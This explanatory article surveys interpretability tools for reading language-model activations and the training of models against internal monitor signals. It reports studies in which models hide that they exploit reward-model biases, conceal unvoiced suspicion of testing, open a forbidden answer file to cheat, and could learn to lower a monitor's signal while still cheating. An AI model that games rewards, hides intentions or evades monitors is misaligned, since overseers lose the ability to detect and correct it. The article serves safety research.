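The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because training can't adjust a word by a tiny amount, as it can a feature's strength. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write explanations like those that led to smaller reconstruction errors.

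The verbalizer writes nonsense at first, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began by training both halves on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this step, the two halves explained roughly 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations, and the later training raised that to 60% to 80%.

The loss doesn't require the explanations to be true, or even readable. The two halves could develop a private code, in which the reconstructor interprets words differently from people. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

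The researchers also tested whether the explanations describe something the model uses. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the explanation to fit "mouse" instead, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They used the difference between the two results as a steering direction. With enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme, but only about half of the attempts gave the intended result, and some of the verses were odd.

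A second test is more convincing because the edit didn't name the output. The researchers asked the model for an odd number, while its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the difference, the model gave odd answers much more often.

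### Checking for unspoken suspicion

Developers particularly want to know whether a model suspects that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would in use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model check the explanations for 50 random tokens from each response for signs of this suspicion. Signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion.

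The researchers couldn't check directly what the model believed, so they tested the measure by changing things that should affect it. Signs of suspicion became more common when they steered the model toward awareness of testing and less common when they steered it away. Making the prompts more realistic also tended to reduce these signs. This is decent evidence that the measure rises and falls with the model's suspicion, but it doesn't give the true rate. On a test about blackmail, the method found suspicion less often than it appeared in the model's written reasoning, apparently because 50 tokens were a small sample of a very long response.

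### Where the explanations are wrong

NLA explanations contain many false statements. One explanation of a text about Korean history named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

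An invented motive is much harder to catch than an invented quotation, which anyone can check against the text. The researchers measured errors only for claims about the text. The verbalizer might also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Its initial training may have encouraged this, since the researchers prompted Opus 4.5 to write the summaries by imagining what a language model would be "thinking about".

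One audit shows why people have to read the results carefully. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a tool rigged to return 492. The model gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. Explanations referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph partly supported this interpretation by showing that the model had worked out an answer ending in 91 before it called the tool.

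### An audit with and without features

NLAs have also had the kind of controlled test that features needed, in which auditors differ only in their tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about a fictional Oxford study from planted documents. The study listed 52 supposed biases in the reward models that score chatbots' answers during training, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so. An agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting such biases.

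Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without seeing the training data, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs didn't reliably help in any version of the test. They revealed features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

The SAE was trained only on generic text. In earlier Anthropic work, agents succeeded with an SAE trained partly on the planted documents, but a developer looking for an unknown problem couldn't count on the training data including the relevant documents. The NLA wasn't trained on the planted documents either, but it started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it inherited some knowledge of them. This advantage is fair because a developer could also copy its own model.

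The NLA agents still failed at least 85% of the time. Running more audits would help. If each has a 13% chance of success and the chances are independent, at least one of ten will succeed 75% of the time. But someone would have to recognise a correct report among the ten. The choice of layer also mattered, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which one to read. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

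### The Jacobian lens

The other method is much simpler. VocabProj's direct comparison with output tokens works poorly in earlier layers, because the rest of the network transforms an activation before the model scores anything. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates the average effect of that transformation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Anthropic paper that introduced it, calculates how a small change to an activation at one layer would change the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages these effects over 1,000 prompts to get one matrix, J, for each layer. The score for every token is then

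scores = W_U · norm(Jx)

Here W_U is the same matrix as in VocabProj, and norm is the model's usual rescaling. In the earlier example, x was (0.6, 0.8), the row for "war" was (1, 2) and the row for "soup" was (2, −1). Reading x directly gives "war" a score of 2.2 and "soup" 0.4. Now suppose the later layers turn every activation by 90 degrees, so that (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.8, −0.6). The scores become −0.4 for "war" and 2.2 for "soup", so the direct reading would have picked the wrong word.

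The J-lens produces a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, so the J-lens works a little like a labeled dictionary. There are more tokens than dimensions, and some mixture of these directions could describe almost any activation. The paper therefore defines the J-space as whatever can be built from a small number of these directions with only positive strengths.

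According to Anthropic, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts when the J-space was suppressed, but it lost more complex abilities. The company interprets this to mean that the J-space holds concepts the model can use for many purposes. For example, once "France" is active there, the model can use it to name the country's capital, currency or continent.

The lens can also reveal concepts that are absent from the text. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-space, and suppressing them sometimes brought out malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. "Secretly" and "trick" appeared in the J-space of a model trained to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" appeared in that of a model trained to exploit biases in its reward model.

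These lists are suggestive, but they leave out how the words relate. "Trick" could mean that the model is planning a trick or that it has noticed one. The basic lens can name a concept only if it fits in one token. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model and mainly show the next word in the last few layers. Averaging could also hide an effect that occurs only in unusual contexts, which might include the ones that worry people most. Because most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space, a list without worrying words doesn't rule out a problem.

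### How the methods compare

| | SAE features | NLA | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare concepts | Often missing unless the dictionary is very large | No fixed list, but no guarantee of a mention | Mainly those with a one-token name |
| Typical error | A label that is too narrow, too broad or full of holes | A fluent statement that is false | A word without its context |
| Cost per token read | One pass through a small network | About 500 generated tokens | Two matrix multiplications |
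| After further training | Effects can change between stages | Seems to transfer, on informal evidence | Needs a new average over prompts |
| What a person reads | Dozens of labels or more | A few short paragraphs | A ranked list of words |

NLAs take too much compute to monitor everything. The verbalizer is as big as the model it reads, and covering every token would mean generating roughly 500 times as much text as the model itself does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find this impractical even for a single transcript if it is longer than about 10,000 tokens. At that length, the output would come to 5 million tokens, which would take a person about 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Training also takes a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model took 16 GPUs a day and a half, and a frontier model would need far more.

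NLAs therefore seem best for audits and investigations, where people can choose what to read and check it afterwards. SAE features and the J-lens take little enough compute to run on every token, but that doesn't make them accurate alarms. If people already know what they want to detect, a probe is still the obvious tool. Auditors and investigators most need a known error rate for claims about what a model intends, and NLAs, SAE features and the J-lens all lack one.

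SAEs and probes apply simple operations to the activation, so they have less room than NLAs to report something that isn't there. Some dangerous information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, might also be hard for a model to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't know whether an NLA would detect it, but a method that works directly on the activation might.

### Rewarding a model for what happens inside it

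In November 2026 Goodfire went a step further and used internal signals to train a model. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a number puzzle called Countdown. The answer was in a second file, which the researchers told the model not to read. The model could earn full reward by reading it anyway, or by learning that the answer was always at the bottom of a given range. The researchers found a direction for cheating with a probe or a difference of means, and penalised the model when its activations pointed that way. In simplified form,

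reward = task score − λs

where s is the strength of the cheating signal and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Booth reported the results for TIME in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Ordinary training taught the models to open the forbidden file almost every time, and the penalty reduced this to nearly zero. The researchers then gave the models chess puzzles with a forbidden file of solutions, without training them on chess. The model trained without the penalty opened the file 99% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the model trained with it. Filtering, an alternative to the penalty, worked in only one of three training runs.

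The difference is very large, but the models were about 1/300 the size of frontier systems, and the puzzle made good behaviour easy because a model that avoided the file could still get full reward by learning one simple rule. On a hard programming task, the model might be unable to find an honest solution, and the pressure to cheat would be much greater. The chess test changed the subject but kept the same kind of cheating, so it doesn't show that the penalty would prevent other kinds. Thomas Fel, who co-wrote the paper, expects larger models to have cleaner internal concepts, which would help, but there is still little evidence that they do.

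### Satisfying the monitor

Many researchers are wary of training on internal signals because the model may learn to lower the monitor's signal without behaving better. Suppose the reward is the task score minus λ times the signal, with λ = 0.5. Honest work scores 0.6 and produces no signal, so its reward is 0.6. Cheating scores 1 and produces a signal of 1, so its reward is 0.5. If the model's internals change until cheating produces a signal of only 0.2, the reward for cheating rises to 0.9. Training can therefore increase the reward either by making the model honest or by hiding its cheating from the monitor, and in the second case the developer sees a low signal while the model still cheats.

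In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project on a model with half a billion parameters, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) saw a related failure. A probe could detect almost perfectly whether the model had solved a Countdown problem, but the model's performance collapsed when they added that probe to the reward. So a probe can be very accurate on a finished model and still be a bad target for training.

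Goodfire says the information moves but doesn't disappear. Its original probe became less reliable after training, but a new probe fitted to the changed model scored 0.97 to 0.98 at every stage, where 1 is perfect. Fel told Booth that more sophisticated statistical tools could pick up signals that a simple probe missed.

That partly answers the worry, since the information was still readable after this training in this small model. But fitting a new probe requires labelled examples of the changed model cheating. These are easy to get in Goodfire's puzzle, where anyone can check whether the model opened the file. Nobody can check for a hidden intention that way, and hidden intentions are what people would most need the new probe to detect.

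Some designs avoid part of the problem. In earlier work on reducing false statements, Goodfire ran its probes on a frozen copy of the model instead of the one in training. The model couldn't affect the score by changing its own internals, though it could still learn to write text that the probes scored well. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* instead trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and never rewarded the good behaviour itself. The model then behaved better even without interruptions, and suppressing the new concepts in its J-space mostly reversed the improvement.

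Experiments can show how accurate a monitor has to be for training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares probes and language-model judges with artificial monitors that are right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. It also trains one model with no loophole and one with an unmonitored loophole, as upper and lower reference points. Repeating the test on a larger model with harder tasks would be a good check on Goodfire's results.

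Whatever the method, a signal used in the reward is no longer independent evidence that the training worked. A developer would need to reserve other measures for the final check.

### When AI agents do the reading

People can't read this much output, so AI agents increasingly read it for them. In the auditing test, one Claude model investigated and another graded the reports. Plain-text explanations suit this arrangement because an agent can search and group thousands of them, then give a person a page of findings.

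Some of these judges agree well with people. Two of the NLA researchers graded 186 explanations for signs that the model suspected a test, and the automated grader matched them 97% of the time. But each step adds errors. If the verbalizer, the agent and the summary are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. Models from the same company may make related errors, so a second model could accept the first one's mistake.

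An agent's habits also determine what it looks for. In the audit, agents that could search all the training data did worse than agents that could search only the first part, which contained the planted documents. The agents with full access seemed to assume that the problem came from the later stages of training, so they mostly searched there. A person who read only the final summary might not learn that the agent had barely searched the first part.

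Asking direct questions has a similar risk. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained models to answer questions about activations, and small changes in wording shifted the scores by up to 10%. The models sometimes gave confident, made-up answers based on a cue in the question. The researchers consider unprompted explanations better evidence because no question has suggested the answer.

Spot checks by people help, but they can't rule out rare failures. If a person checks 300 conversations that the agents have cleared and finds no problems, the true rate of missed problems could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean checks, or about two and a half working years for one person at a minute each. People therefore have to choose carefully which conversations to check, and every summary should link back to the transcript,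 the token and the raw reading behind it.

### Who can look inside a closed model

People outside Anthropic can use most of these tools on open models. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* lists public tools for NLAs from May 2026 and for the J-lens from July, and Anthropic has released its NLA training code. Fireworks AI, which sells access to models, has run the J-lens on Kimi K3, an open-weight model. On a prompt about citrus fruit, related words were among the lens's top ten at 8 of 10 token positions, and none appeared on an arithmetic prompt. This was an easy test, but it shows that outsiders can apply the lens to a large model.

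Outside evaluators can't use these methods on a closed model without the developer's help, because all of them need the model's activations. The J-lens also needs a way to trace effects backward through the network, and an NLA needs full copies of the model. The developer could let evaluators run their own tools on its computers without giving them the model, but the evaluators would still need to know that they were testing the version people use.

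Even a published result can be hard for outsiders to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their experiment with odd and even numbers depends on small details of how the model runs, and that it doesn't seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.
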